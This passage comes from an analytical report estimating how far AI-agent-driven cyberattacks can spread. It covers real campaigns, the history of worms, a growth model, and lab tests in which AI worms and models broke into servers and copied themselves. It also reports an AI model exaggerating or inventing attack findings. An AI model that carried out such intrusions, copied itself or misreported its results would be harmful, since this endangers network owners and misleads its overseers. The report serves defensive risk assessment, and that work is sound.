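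The rate also counts successes across up to 100 rounds, in which the tool kept what had worked and retried the rest, so the chance of success on a single try was lower.

Blackpoint found a summary from 1 September that sorts 291 failed targets by cause. It would be wrong to add these to the 440 successes, because the total of 731 is 214 more than the 517 targets in the first run. Many of the failures must have succeeded later or come from servers added since. In 60 of the 291 cases, the attacker's code had already run on the server, which most people would call a compromise.

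With those corrections, e was probably well over half for servers that were reachable and still unpatched within a week of the fix. That is in line with the best agent's 69% on prepared servers, although the PaperCut attacker worked with one pair of flaws and had time to perfect the exploit.

The value of h, the share of successes that give lasting or wide control, depends on what counts as control. The attacker broke into 440 servers and went on to gain domain administrator control at 12 of them, or 2.7%. (GreyNoise's timeline puts the first of these in Australia, but its table shows none there, so the true number might be 13.) The 2.7% is a minimum, because the attacker left many victims alone for days after breaking in. Gaining control of a domain took between 5 and 144 minutes.

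A looser definition of lasting access gives a higher share. By 3 September, the attacker's files showed at least 27 servers where every stage on the attacker's checklist was complete, including a working administrator account. If stolen passwords that still work count as lasting access, h could be as high as 64%, the share of servers from which the attacker stole credentials.

The 2.7% contrasts with the results of the UK institute's tests on simulated networks, where the best models went from a foothold to full control in most runs. The PaperCut agents used a different model, and some victims had security software that blocked parts of the attack. It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from defences without knowing for how many victims the attacker seriously tried to get beyond a foothold.

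### Eleven organisations in 26 seconds

The attacker created an empty workspace at 14:44 on 31 August and broke into the first real server at 18:39, just under four hours later. The attacker gained control of that organisation's domain at 21:00.

The main campaign began at 08:30 the next morning and reached 11 organisations in its first 26 seconds. The attacker made 78 break-ins in the first hour and the last ones on the afternoon of 2 September, 31 hours after the launch. In all, the attacker compromised 440 servers, an average of about 14 an hour. At the pace of the first 26 seconds, that would have taken about 17 minutes. A tool that works on up to 200 targets at once will break into the easiest ones at almost the same time, so the first 26 seconds are no guide to how long a larger campaign would take.

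They are also weak evidence about AI because, according to Blackpoint, the program that attacked many servers at once was ordinary automation, as were the filters and retry scripts. The Mirai botnet also spread by ordinary automation in 2016. AI made more difference in the four hours of preparation, when the agents compared the patched and unpatched software, worked out the flaws, built a practice network and turned a working exploit into a tool for hundreds of targets.

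AI also helped fix the attack tool. The tool failed on many servers because its parallel runs were competing for the same network port, and the notes record both this cause and the fix. Another fix, for servers that accepted only encrypted connections, let the tool complete the attack on eight more. A criminal without agents could make the same fixes, but would first have to read through hundreds of error messages.

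### Why attempts failed

These are the causes that the attacker's notes gave for the 291 failures:

| What happened | Targets | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attack ran but the expected output never appeared | 161 | 55% |
| Code ran, but creating an administrator account failed | 60 | 21% |
| The server didn't accept the changed settings | 56 | 19% |
| The connection timed out | 12 | 4% |
| Other | 2 | 1% |

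According to the notes, Windows refused permission on 19 of the 60, at least 17 couldn't reach their domain, and seven weren't running Windows. The remaining 17 had rarer problems.

Most of these failures seem to have happened because the tool didn't fit the machine, not because a defender stepped in. This affects estimates of how far attacks could reach, because an agent can read the error, change the tool and try again, while a person might not bother for one more school's print server. A test that stops after three attempts would miss any success that came later.

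GreyNoise reports at least one case in which a filter stopped an attack. The attack failed on 1 September because the target was behind Cloudflare's web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach the server. Filters may have caused other failures too, since an attacker can't always tell a blocked request from a broken one.

### What the human did and what the agents did

The attacker used OpenAI's Codex, a program that lets a model run commands and edit files, but connected it to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attack therefore did not involve OpenAI's own models or their safeguards.

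GreyNoise reports that the attacker used hundreds of agents. A person still gave them their tasks, interrupted a long scan and received at least one request for permission to continue. The agents did most of the engineering and kept notes so a new session could continue where the last one stopped. Blackpoint concludes that the campaign "is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation", and its files don't show which decisions the agents made alone.

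The attacker also supplied a list of 28 countries to avoid, beginning with Russia and China. The agents still compromised 20 servers in eight of those countries: nine in South Africa, five in Brazil, and one each in China, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Zimbabwe. One of the South African break-ins led to domain administrator control.

GreyNoise treats this as agents departing from their instructions, but there are more mundane explanations. The attacker looked up each address in a free location database, which may have listed some servers under the wrong country. Blackpoint also found a later instruction to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new lists. Those four countries account for 16 of the 20 servers, so the original filter may never have worked properly for them. Either way, an attacker's stated limits are weak protection.

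### How large the campaign was

The PaperCut attacker broke into 395 organisations in about two days, while the two busiest ransomware groups each list about 115 victims a month. But the attacker had only gained access, and GreyNoise doesn't know whether extortion will follow or whether the attacker means to sell the access to others. At the 2026 price of $439 per organisation, the access would be worth about $173,000 if all of it could be sold. This fits the earlier evidence that a lack of access doesn't limit ransomware gangs.

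Other AI-assisted campaigns have reached a similar size. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used several commercial AI services to compromise over 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries.

Both are tiny compared with the billions of connected devices. The PaperCut attacker still had newly found servers to try on 2 September, but taking over every address on the broadest list would have given the attacker only 4,107 machines.

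### The campaign in which the agent got nowhere

Unit 42 studied an attacker in Zhuhai, China, who ran attacks both by hand and with an AI agent. The agent used a DeepSeek model and received instructions through the messaging app Telegram. Unit 42 recovered a session from 7 May 2026 in which the agent was given an initial task and kept working, and the investigators found no further instructions.

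The agent first tried a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 Langflow servers. One ran a vulnerable version but lacked a setting the attack needed. The agent then compared ten families of products and switched to n8n, which automates office tasks. The search engine Fofa listed 647,017 copies of n8n, 25,209 of them in China.

The agent sampled about 100 addresses from the Chinese list and checked the versions of roughly 40. Most of the systems it contacted were unreachable or didn't respond, as expected, since only 20% of the search engine's entries were live in Censys' comparison. Three ran vulnerable versions. The attack also needed a form that people could fill in without logging in. None of the three had one, and neither did any of the 50 or more other Chinese targets the agent scanned next.

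Counting by version would have put f at three in 40, or 7.5%, for this group. Multiplying Fofa's 647,017 by that rate would give about 48,500 vulnerable servers. But the agent's own search found no servers it could use, so f was zero for the attack it had.

The attacker did better by hand than with an agent, taking data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix equipment and running commands on 11 servers that ran Marimo, a programming tool. The attacker also tried nine Tomcat web servers and three VPN devices by hand, with no confirmed success. The manual attacks used different flaws, which may have been easier to exploit, so these results don't show that people are better hackers than agents. The 14 manual successes also can't be turned into a success rate, because Unit 42 counts over 460 targets for both methods together, and the attacker had deleted a file that listed an unknown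 number of others.

Unit 42 says the attack failed by a "narrow" margin, since weaker settings would have let the agent in. It also says that the agent did in minutes targeting work that would have taken hundreds of hours by hand. That estimate seems high for a survey of ten products and about 40 version checks.

### A zero-day after two failures

The MONAI Label attack, which Amazon investigated, also had mixed results. On 10 September, Amazon's researchers found the attacker's control panel for Cairn, a free framework that runs AI agents for penetration testing (attacks that companies commission to test their own defences). The panel had no password, so the researchers could read the attacker's prompts and the agents' replies. The attacker had given the agents a list of university servers in East Asia and told them to get control of a command line. Amazon links the attacker to China with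 moderate confidence.

The campaign lasted about 48 hours. The agents took 148 steps over 16 hours against a university database and failed. Greig (2026) reports in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* that they spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations on another server. That attempt failed too, as Constantin also reports.

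The third target ran MONAI Label, in which the agents found a previously unknown flaw. In the widely reported 11 minutes, they went from exploring the application to writing files on the server. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that they gained full control only in a later session. The attacker then gave the agents a connection into a second university that used MONAI Label. Greig reports that break-in as fact, but The Hacker News says Amazon believes it happened and has not confirmed it.

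Three attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, and the one that succeeded was against unusually weak software. MONAI Label doesn't require a login unless its owner turns that on, and its newest release dated from 2024. Finding a flaw there is much easier than finding one in PHP.

Amazon's case matters more for what it implies about obscure programs. MONAI Label is a research tool, so it probably runs on few reachable servers, and a skilled person might not think it worth a day's search for flaws. An agent can examine whatever is running on the target. Each obscure program adds few machines to the total, but there are a great many such programs, and an unreported flaw affects nearly every copy.

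Repairs can also take longer for small projects. The maintainers corrected the source code on 19 October, but owners still had no fixed version to install on 21 November. CISA nevertheless gave federal agencies until 26 November to deal with the flaw.

### Google and the first attack with nobody in the loop

On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of agents. Its main example is a system Google's researchers named exploit_agent. When a software maker releases a patch, the system compares the old code with the new, infers the flaw, writes an exploit and uses it against unpatched machines.

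Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google believes this was the first attack in which AI ran every stage without a human in the loop. The researchers found data from victims on the attackers' server, much of it pointing to French websites in media, entertainment and education, so at least some attacks worked. But Matthews (2026) points out in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, so the case provides no value for e.

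"Without a human in the loop" means nobody had to direct the steps. People still set the system up, and its configuration file includes instructions on where the user should enter access keys for AI services. The attackers may also have picked the French sites.

An attack system that waits for patches to be released depends on owners being slow to install them, so it mainly lets attackers start earlier on the survival curve, when more machines are still unpatched. Matthews quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, as saying that attackers are mostly still going after known, unfixed problems, only faster and on a larger scale.

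Many AI-written exploits don't work. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the PHP2Shell patches, and Google judged that most were non-functional and probably AI-generated. Counting published exploits would greatly overstate the danger. Google also counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise is sharp, but it covers only one month, and the count doesn't separate zero-days found by AI from the rest.

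The tools are spreading. Google saw attackers use Cairn against the US aerospace sector, and use PentAGI, another free framework, to scan organisations across Asia. Greig reports an FBI warning about a third, Artex, which attackers have used against South Korean and Japanese financial institutions. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) says that attackers used Cairn to breach targets autonomously. The failed session with n8n took place six months before that paper came out, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

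### The espionage case of 2025

Anthropic made a similar claim before Google did, announcing in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool for espionage. CYFIRMA's *The Large-Scale AI-Powered Cyberattack* (2025) says that the group targeted nearly 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and compromised several.

Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Security researchers questioned how meaningful this figure was. An AI can do most of the steps in an attack while exercising little of the judgement, because scanning a network takes many small steps and choosing a victim takes one. Anthropic also said that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its findings or made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work.

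Critics also objected that Anthropic had published none of the usual technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other companies could use to check its account or look for more victims. Most of the evidence was in Anthropic's own records, although CYFIRMA calls the case "widely verified". GreyNoise and Blackpoint, by contrast, published the PaperCut attacker's address and file fingerprints, and their accounts support each other.

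The dispute over the right percentage for 2025 matters somewhat less now, because the cases from 2026 leave little doubt that agents can carry out most of the steps in an attack. The 2025 case is now mainly useful as a reminder to ask what was counted as "work" when a report gives a percentage of it.

### What 793 banned accounts asked for

Single cases attract attention because they are unusual. For its 2026 report, Verizon worked with Anthropic to examine a broader sample of 793 accounts that Anthropic had banned for misuse. The median account sought help with 15 attack techniques, and less than 2.5% of the observations involved rare techniques.

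The median of 15 suggests that most of these people used AI for many parts of an attack instead of one difficult step. The low figure for rare techniques supports Hultquist's view that AI mostly makes familiar methods faster, and the PaperCut case also fits this view. MONAI Label is partly an exception because the flaw was new, although programmers have known about that kind of flaw for decades.

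The 2.5% is a share of observations, so the share of accounts that asked about a rare technique could be much higher. Suppose each observation is one account seeking one technique, and the mean number per account is 15, the same as the median. There would then be about 11,900 observations, up to 300 of them involving rare techniques. If each of those 300 came from a different account, more than a third of the accounts would have asked about a rare technique.

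The accounts show what people asked for, not what they achieved, so the study can't be used to estimate e or the number of victims. It also covers only people Anthropic caught, and those who hid their purpose better may have sought different things.

### How attacks become known

The known cases came to light in only a few ways:

| Case | Targets | Compromised | What gave it away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
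| PaperCut | 517 in the first full run | At least 440 | An open web directory |
| Agent in Unit 42's May case | 84 Langflow servers, about 100 n8n addresses | None | An open file server |
| MONAI Label | 3 servers at first | 1 confirmed | A control panel without a password |
| exploit_agent | Not given | Not given | An exposed server |
| Espionage in 2025 | Nearly 30 organisations | Several | Anthropic's monitoring of its model |

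In four of the five cases, investigators could read the attackers' files because a person or an agent had left a server open. In Unit 42's case, the agent started a file server in its home folder when the attacker sent it an order by Telegram. This exposed access keys, target lists and session logs to the internet. The attacker had been careful elsewhere, deleting files after use. Agents that make this kind of mistake may be easier to catch than people, which would make agents look more common in attacks than they are.

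Probably the stronger effect is that careful attackers are missing. Somebody who closes their servers and runs a downloaded model on their own machines gives neither a passing researcher nor an AI company anything to read. The victim's records may not help either, because an exploit looks much alike whether an agent or a script sent it. (Google's researchers do say that the new tools leave noisy traces, so this may be changing.)

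The known cases are therefore a minimum. If one operation in five leaves a server open and somebody finds it, four cases discovered this way would imply about 20 operations, or about 200 if the share is one in 50. The total can't be calculated from the known cases because nobody knows the share.

It's less clear whether selection makes the known success rates too high or too low. Careless attackers may also be worse at breaking in, which would make the known rates too low. But security companies choose what to publish, and a campaign with 440 victims makes a better report than a failed attack. Most of these companies also sell protection against the attacks they describe. The PaperCut and MONAI Label records include failures because investigators had the whole log. Cases known only from their victims would leave such failures out.

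Decoys avoid some of this bias, since they don't depend on the attacker leaving a server open. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, Artex agents sent Amazon's decoys requests that contained the agents' working memory of other attacks. Moses reports that the memory came from campaigns by several attackers. Decoys still tend to miss attackers who go after only chosen targets.

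## Estimating how far an attack can spread and how long it can last

The PaperCut attacker worked through a list of targets from a central machine. A worm, by contrast, is a program that copies itself onto each machine it breaks into and attacks others from there, so each new victim speeds up the attack. Claims that an AI could take over most of the internet often assume something like a worm, because nobody has to supply the machines it attacks from.

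A central attack finds victims at a fairly steady rate. At the PaperCut attacker's average of 14 servers an hour, reaching 100,000 would take about ten months. But an attacker can go faster by adding machines. Finding targets needn't be the limit, since Censys can try one port on every IPv4 address in under three minutes.

A worm's other advantages may matter more than its speed. Its attacks come from too many addresses to block one by one, and it can spread inside a network that outsiders can't reach. In July 2001 the Code Red worm attacked Microsoft's web server, IIS. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) reports 390 victims with private addresses, some of which were probably infected by another machine on the same network.

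The disadvantage is that the attacker can't easily correct a mistake. In Code Red's first version, a bug made every copy try the same addresses in the same order. New copies found nothing that earlier ones had missed, so the worm reached few machines.

### A simple model of growth

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a model to Code Red's corrected version. It is the same equation that describes a simple epidemic:

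dI/dt = b × I × (1 − I/N)

- I is the number of infected machines at time t.
- dI/dt is the number of new infections per hour at that moment.
- b is the number of new victims that each infected machine finds per hour at the start, when almost nobody else has the worm.
- N is the number of vulnerable machines that the worm can reach. (In the five-factor chain, N meant all machines of one kind, so this N corresponds to the chain's N × a × f.)
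- 1 − I/N is the share of vulnerable machines that don't have the worm yet.

The model assumes that N stays fixed, that infected machines stay infected, and that each is equally likely to attack any other. Here is an invented example with 100,000 vulnerable machines, 100 of them infected at the start, and b equal to 1 per hour:

| Hours | Infected machines | New infections per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
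| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 734 | 729 |
| 4 | 5,182 | 4,913 |
| 6 | 28,766 | 20,491 |
| 8 | 74,899 | 18,800 |
| 10 | 95,661 | 4,151 |
| 12 | 99,390 | 606 |

The number of infected machines grows more than sevenfold in the first two hours, but by only 28% between hours 8 and 10. Growth slows even though a hundred times as many machines are attacking by then as at hour 2, because most of the vulnerable machines they find are already infected. Doubling b would halve the time the worm takes to spread, but it would still stop at 100,000 infected machines, whether the internet had a million machines or 30 billion.

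### Five worms and where they stopped

The number of machines connected to the internet at the time of Code Red and Slammer comes from *Internet growth*, a table of computers with registered internet names. The table ends at 285 million in July 2004. The internet kept growing after that, so the shares for Conficker and WannaCry, which use the 2004 figure, are upper limits.

| Worm | Connected machines | Infected | Share | What stopped it |
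| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morris, 1988 | 60,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 | 2% to 10% | Disconnection, then patches |
| Code Red, July 2001 | 126 million | 359,000 | 0.3% | Its own programmed stopping time |
| Slammer, 2003 | 172 million | At least 75,000 | 0.04% | It ran out of vulnerable machines |
| Conficker, 2009 | Over 285 million | Under 4 million to 15 million | Under 6% | Nothing fully; owners slowly cleaned or replaced machines |
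| WannaCry, 2017 | Over 285 million | Hundreds of thousands | Under 0.4% | An off switch in its own code |

The Morris worm is reported to have infected the largest share of the internet, but the evidence for its share is the weakest. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, says the press figure of 6,000 infected machines reportedly came from taking an estimate that 10% of the machines at MIT had the worm and applying it to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network put the number at 1,000 to 3,000 machines. Many sites disconnected from the network, programmers posted patches within about a day, and most sites were clear of the worm after two days.

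Code Red infected 359,104 machines in about 13 hours. The model fits its growth fairly well with b at about 1.8 per hour, which implies that the number of infected machines doubled every 23 minutes early on. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives a doubling time of 37 minutes, so b is uncertain even for a well-studied outbreak. Growth had already slowed when the worm switched itself off at midnight.

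The Slammer worm, which attacked Microsoft's database software, shows most clearly how the number of vulnerable machines limits an attack's spread. It infected over 90% of them within ten minutes, but that was only one in 2,300 of the machines then connected to the internet. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. Many sites began filtering the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could.

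The model also predicts Slammer's speed about right. Each copy tried about 4,000 random addresses a second. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, each copy would find one every 14 seconds, and the number of copies would double about every ten seconds. Moore, Paxson and colleagues measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). The model stopped matching the worm's growth only when the worm's own traffic filled the networks.

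Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, is the hardest to count. In early February 2009 its first two versions were active at fewer than 4 million addresses, while other estimates of the total range from 7 to 15 million machines. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed logs that contain 223 million addresses for 2009. That count is so high mainly because home connections change address, so one machine can appear under several. Dividing it by the 285 million machines on the internet in 2004 would give a misleading infection rate of 78%.

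*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days, although a patch had been available for months. The worm stopped spreading when a researcher registered a domain name that it looked up before running.

### What could raise the ceiling

Most of these worms relied mainly on one or two flaws. A worm that could use many flaws would have a larger N, but having more ways to spread doesn't guarantee more victims. Nimda, a worm from September 2001, probably had at least five ways to spread. Yet Staniford and colleagues report that one laboratory saw attacks from 63,000 machines infected with Nimda, compared with 139,000 infected with Code Red. The Nimda count may be too low because it includes only attacks on web servers.

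A worm run by an AI agent could adapt as it spreads. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so it can no longer spread once owners have patched the flaws it uses. An agent can examine each machine and try whatever seems likely to work there, including exploiting a settings mistake that no patch would fix. It can also use flaws published after its release.

Stolen credentials further increase N, the maximum number of machines an attack can reach, because an attacker with a working password can log in to a fully patched machine. If a worm finds an administrator's password on one computer, N grows to include every machine that accepts that password.

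Compromising a shared supplier can raise the limit on an attack's spread most abruptly. If an attacker gets malicious code into a software update, the supplier's own system delivers it, even to machines that are patched or that the attacker couldn't reach directly. The limit becomes the number of customers who install the update, and those who update promptly get the malicious code first. In 2020 spies put a back door into updates for SolarWinds' network-management software, and the company estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed it. NotPetya, which caused over $10 billion in damage in 2017, got into many companies through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and then spread as a worm.

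An AI agent could try to compromise many suppliers at once. In the UK institute's test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to one software project. But few suppliers serve more than a small share of the world's machines, and the largest also have the most people checking their updates.

### Tests of AI agents that spread by themselves

Guan and colleagues tested an AI-driven worm in 2026 on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which included Windows and Linux servers and simulated smart devices. They used a published model from 2025, and nobody helped the worm after its release. Every machine had at least one flaw and could connect to all the others, and none had security software.

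In 15 seven-day runs on a network of 33 machines, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines on average (70%) and started a copy of itself on 20.4 (61.8%). The paper reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is the percentage of correctly identified flaws that it exploited (23.1 of 31.3).

The worm gained control in 44% of single attempts. Most failures came from faulty code rather than a bad plan, and other copies of the worm could try the same machine again later. On three machines with flaws published after the model's training, the worm used public information about the flaws to gain control in 41 of 67 attempts.

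The 61.8% success rate was on machines that all had flaws. If only 10% of the machines on a network had flaws, then at the same success rate the worm would infect about 6% of the network, and it would first have to find the flawed machines.

The worm took about five days to reach half the network. At first it grew roughly linearly rather than exponentially, probably because all copies shared a fixed pool of computing power. Each new victim gave the worm another machine to attack from, but no extra capacity to plan attacks. The simple model would overstate the growth of a worm with this limit.

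*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) tested whether a model could break into a server, copy a complete AI model onto it and get the copy running. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Both copied a published model because they had no access to their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, a small published model, copied itself in 33% of runs. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. Newer models would probably do better on the same servers.

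In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started in Canada and copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with each copy attacking the next server. A worm grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy on average, so at a 33% success rate, each copy would have to attack more than three suitable servers on average.

The researchers made the servers easy to break into, left them undefended and told the agent which one to attack. Air and colleagues say the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough.

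*AgentWorm* (2026) describes another kind of worm, a piece of text that spreads between AI assistants that read and pass on each other's messages. It doesn't need to exploit a flaw in a server, so the most it can reach is the number of connected assistants that would act on the text.

### Why most compromised devices can't run the model

Guan and colleagues' model needs a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, with 80 GB of memory. Home routers and cameras have far less. The paper estimates that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years, and that most of them have enough memory. That is at most one GPU for every 1,600 connected devices, of which there are roughly 32 billion worldwide. Many of these GPUs share a server, and few of those servers accept connections from strangers. The most powerful home graphics cards can run small models, which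 adds to the supply of usable machines, but the strongest models need far more hardware.

A model's size also slows its spread. The largest model that Air and colleagues copied is about 119 GB and would take 26 hours to upload over a 10-megabit-a-second home connection. By comparison, the Slammer worm fitted into a single 404-byte message.

A compromised camera can still take part by relaying messages between the target and a GPU elsewhere. In Guan and colleagues' tests, each GPU could handle about three to six requests at once, so an attacker with 1,000 GPUs could serve about 3,000 to 6,000 at a time, even with Kimwolf's 2 million devices relaying messages.

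The researchers provided the GPUs in the main runs, so those runs didn't test whether the worm could supply its own computing power. In a separate test, they gave the agent administrator access to machines with GPUs, and it set up both the model and a working copy of the worm in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues showed that each part can work, but not that the whole worm could sustain itself on stolen GPUs.

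An attacker can avoid most of these costs by using AI only to write the attack and leaving the spreading to an ordinary program, much as the PaperCut attacker did from a central machine. The worm could be small and fast, but it couldn't adapt to machines its author hadn't planned for.

### What slows an attack or shrinks its ceiling

Variety in software keeps N small. According to GAO, an estimated three-quarters of the computers on the internet in 1988 ran some version of the Unix operating system, but the Morris worm infected only two makes of machine. An adaptive agent can get past some of this variety, but in Guan and colleagues' tests it needed hundreds of requests to the model for each target.

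Owners also clean up during an outbreak. If they clean a share c of the infected machines every hour, the model becomes:

dI/dt = b × I × (1 − I/N) − c × I

If cleaned machines can catch the worm again, the number infected levels off at N × (1 − c/b), and the worm dies out if c is larger than b. For example, if each infected machine finds one new victim a day (b = 1) and owners clean a quarter of infected machines a day (c = 0.25), the worm levels off at 75% of N. Patching a machine does more than cleaning it, because it permanently removes the machine from N. When Code Red spread, some owners patched their infected servers, while others only restarted them, so those servers could catch the worm again.

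News of an outbreak seems to speed up patching. When Code Red became active again on 1 August 2001, the worm's spread rate, b, had fallen from 1.8 to about 0.7. Staniford and colleagues infer that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in 11 days. By comparison, the share of unpatched machines on Qualys' 2025 curve takes about three weeks to halve after the first week.

Cleaning up infected machines was too slow to matter against Slammer, but it could matter against a worm that needs five days to reach half a network. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion, which would be too late. But Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, so it should be easier to notice than the average intruder. They expect worms of this kind to get faster as models and chips improve.

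An AI company can close an attacker's account, but that doesn't stop a published model running on hacked machines. A worm might also steal access to commercial models from its victims, which would give it a stronger model until the company noticed.

### Breaking in, staying in and making use of the machine

Conficker's operators broke into millions of computers but lost control of most of them within months. Every day, each infected machine looked for instructions at 250 new domain names, and the operators needed to register only one. A group of companies and researchers worked out the names in advance and registered or blocked them all. When the operators raised the number to 50,000 a day, the group kept up. Twice, the group made small errors that let the operators update some of the machines.

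Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million machines still infected with the worm six years later, long after its operators had abandoned them. National centres set up to help owners clean their computers had no visible effect on the rate of cleanup. The worm no longer gave anyone control of these machines, so they shouldn't count toward h, the share of successes that give lasting or wide control. They were still easy targets for other attackers, and some also had another botnet's software.

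An estimate of h therefore needs a date. If an attacker broke into 100,000 machines and still controlled 40,000 after a week but only 5,000 after three months (invented figures), h would be 40% at one week and 5% at three months.

Guan and colleagues argue that an AI-driven worm would have no central point to block, because copies of the model would run on many infected machines. But in their main runs, each copy of the worm sent its requests for reasoning back through earlier copies to the first machine, so disconnecting that machine would have stopped the worm. A worm with no central point would be harder to stop, but its owner would need some other way to send it new orders.

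An attacker who controls a machine can't necessarily use it for anything. Code Red was meant to flood the White House website from the 359,000 machines it infected, but the attack was trivially easy to prevent because the machines targeted a fixed IP address and checked that it was responding before they started. Slammer carried no harmful instructions, but its traffic alone caused flight cancellations and disrupted cash machines.

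Using a hacked machine for something more valuable usually takes further work on each victim. Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers installed the malicious update, and the White House said in February 2021 that the spies had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. That is about 0.6% of 18,000, although the spies probably chose those victims deliberately. AI agents could do more of this work at once, so a future attacker might use a much larger share of the machines it hacks.

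## Putting the figures together into one estimate

There are more complete measurements of Microsoft Exchange than of most server products, so it is a good example for working through the full estimate. Suppose Microsoft discloses a new flaw that lets a stranger run code on an Exchange server and releases a fix the same day. About three weeks later, an attacker tries to exploit the flaw on every Exchange server reachable from the internet.

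### One new flaw in Exchange

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N × a, reachable servers | 70,000 (assumed) | 100,000 (inferred) | 150,000 (assumed) |
| f, share without the fix | 22% | 60% | 85% |
| e, share of attempts that succeed | 3% | 40% (assumed) | 85% |
| h, share of successes that last | 2.7% | 33% | 64% |
| Servers compromised in a lasting way | 12 | 7,900 | 69,000 |

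Scans count only reachable servers, so they give N × a as a single number. The only recent total is from the German cyber agency, which put the number of Exchange servers in Germany at about 23,000 in August 2026. By Help Net Security's figures, Germany had 23% of the world's unpatched Exchange servers that month. BornCity's *Over 28,000 unpatched hybrid Exchange instances (CVE-2025-53786) still online* (2025) implies the same share for a different flaw a year earlier. If Germany also has 23% of all Exchange servers, the world has about 100,000. The true total is higher if German owners patch more slowly than others.

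The low value assumes that Germany has a third of the world's Exchange servers. The high value starts from the roughly 300,000 servers that Rapid7 (2021) found and assumes that the world total has since halved, as Germany's did between 2024 and 2026.

All three values of f come from Germany, and applying them to the world is another assumption. The 85% and 60% are the German agency's figures for August and December, and the 22% uses Shadowserver's lower count. The servers in the 60% run versions that no longer get patches, so in Germany f for a new flaw can't fall below 60% until owners replace them. The share is similar for Zimbra, another mail product. The count of unpatched servers in eSecurity Planet's *274 Zimbra Servers Compromised as 8,200 Remain Unpatched* is about 68% of the Zimbra servers Shadowserver was tracking that month.

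The low value of e is about 3% (274 of 8,200) and comes from the same Zimbra attacks. It is almost certainly too low, because the flaw affects only servers with an unusual setting, nobody knows how many servers the attackers had tried, and the number compromised had risen from 155 to 274 in two days. The high value is the PaperCut attacker's 85%. The security firm watchTowr told owners to assume that any exposed, unpatched PaperCut server had been compromised. That is sensible advice, but the attacker's own files list failures, so the success rate was below 100%. The middle value is slightly below the 44% of single attempts that succeeded in Guan and colleagues' worm tests, because the test machines had no defences.

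The three values for h are shares of compromised PaperCut servers. The attacker got domain administrator control from 2.7% of them, deeper Windows or domain secrets from 33%, and credentials of any kind from 64%. Using the 33% or 64% figure assumes that the stolen secrets would let the attacker back in later.

The high result is over 5,000 times the low one, but the four factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If the factors are independent, we can combine their uncertainties by measuring how far each factor's low value is from its middle value on a logarithmic scale, squaring the distances, adding them and taking the square root. Doing the same with the high values gives a fairer range of about 190 to 25,000 servers.

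### Which factor matters most

Here each factor changes alone, while the others stay at their middle values:

| Factor changed | Result at its low value | Result at its high value | High divided by low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N × a | 5,500 | 11,900 | 2 |
| f | 2,900 | 11,200 | 4 |
| e | 590 | 16,800 | 28 |
| h | 650 | 15,400 | 24 |

The estimate depends most on the success rate, e, and almost as much on h. Much of the uncertainty in h is about what "control" means, and anyone making a claim can remove that part by defining the term. The uncertainty in e is harder to remove, though better tests would reduce it.

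The true figure could be much further below the estimate than above it. Even if every reachable Exchange server had the flaw and every attack succeeded and gave lasting access, the attacker would control 100,000 servers, or about one in every 320,000 devices in the world.

### Trying the method on PaperCut

The PaperCut campaign allows a rough check because its outcome is known. The security firm Field Effect (2026) reported about 1,000 reachable PaperCut servers at the end of August. This is consistent with GreyNoise's timeline, in which the attacker was working with 1,005 candidate addresses on 31 August. CISA listed the flaws the same day, and on Qualys' average curve f would be 86% at that point. For e, we use the best agent's score on prepared servers, which was 69%.

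1,000 × 86% × 69% = 590 servers

The attacker compromised at least 440, so the estimate is about a third too high. The attacker tried to avoid 28 countries, which would explain some of the difference, and owners of PaperCut servers may have patched faster than average. An error of a third is small compared with the uncertainties in the Exchange estimate, but this is only one case, and the check doesn't test h.

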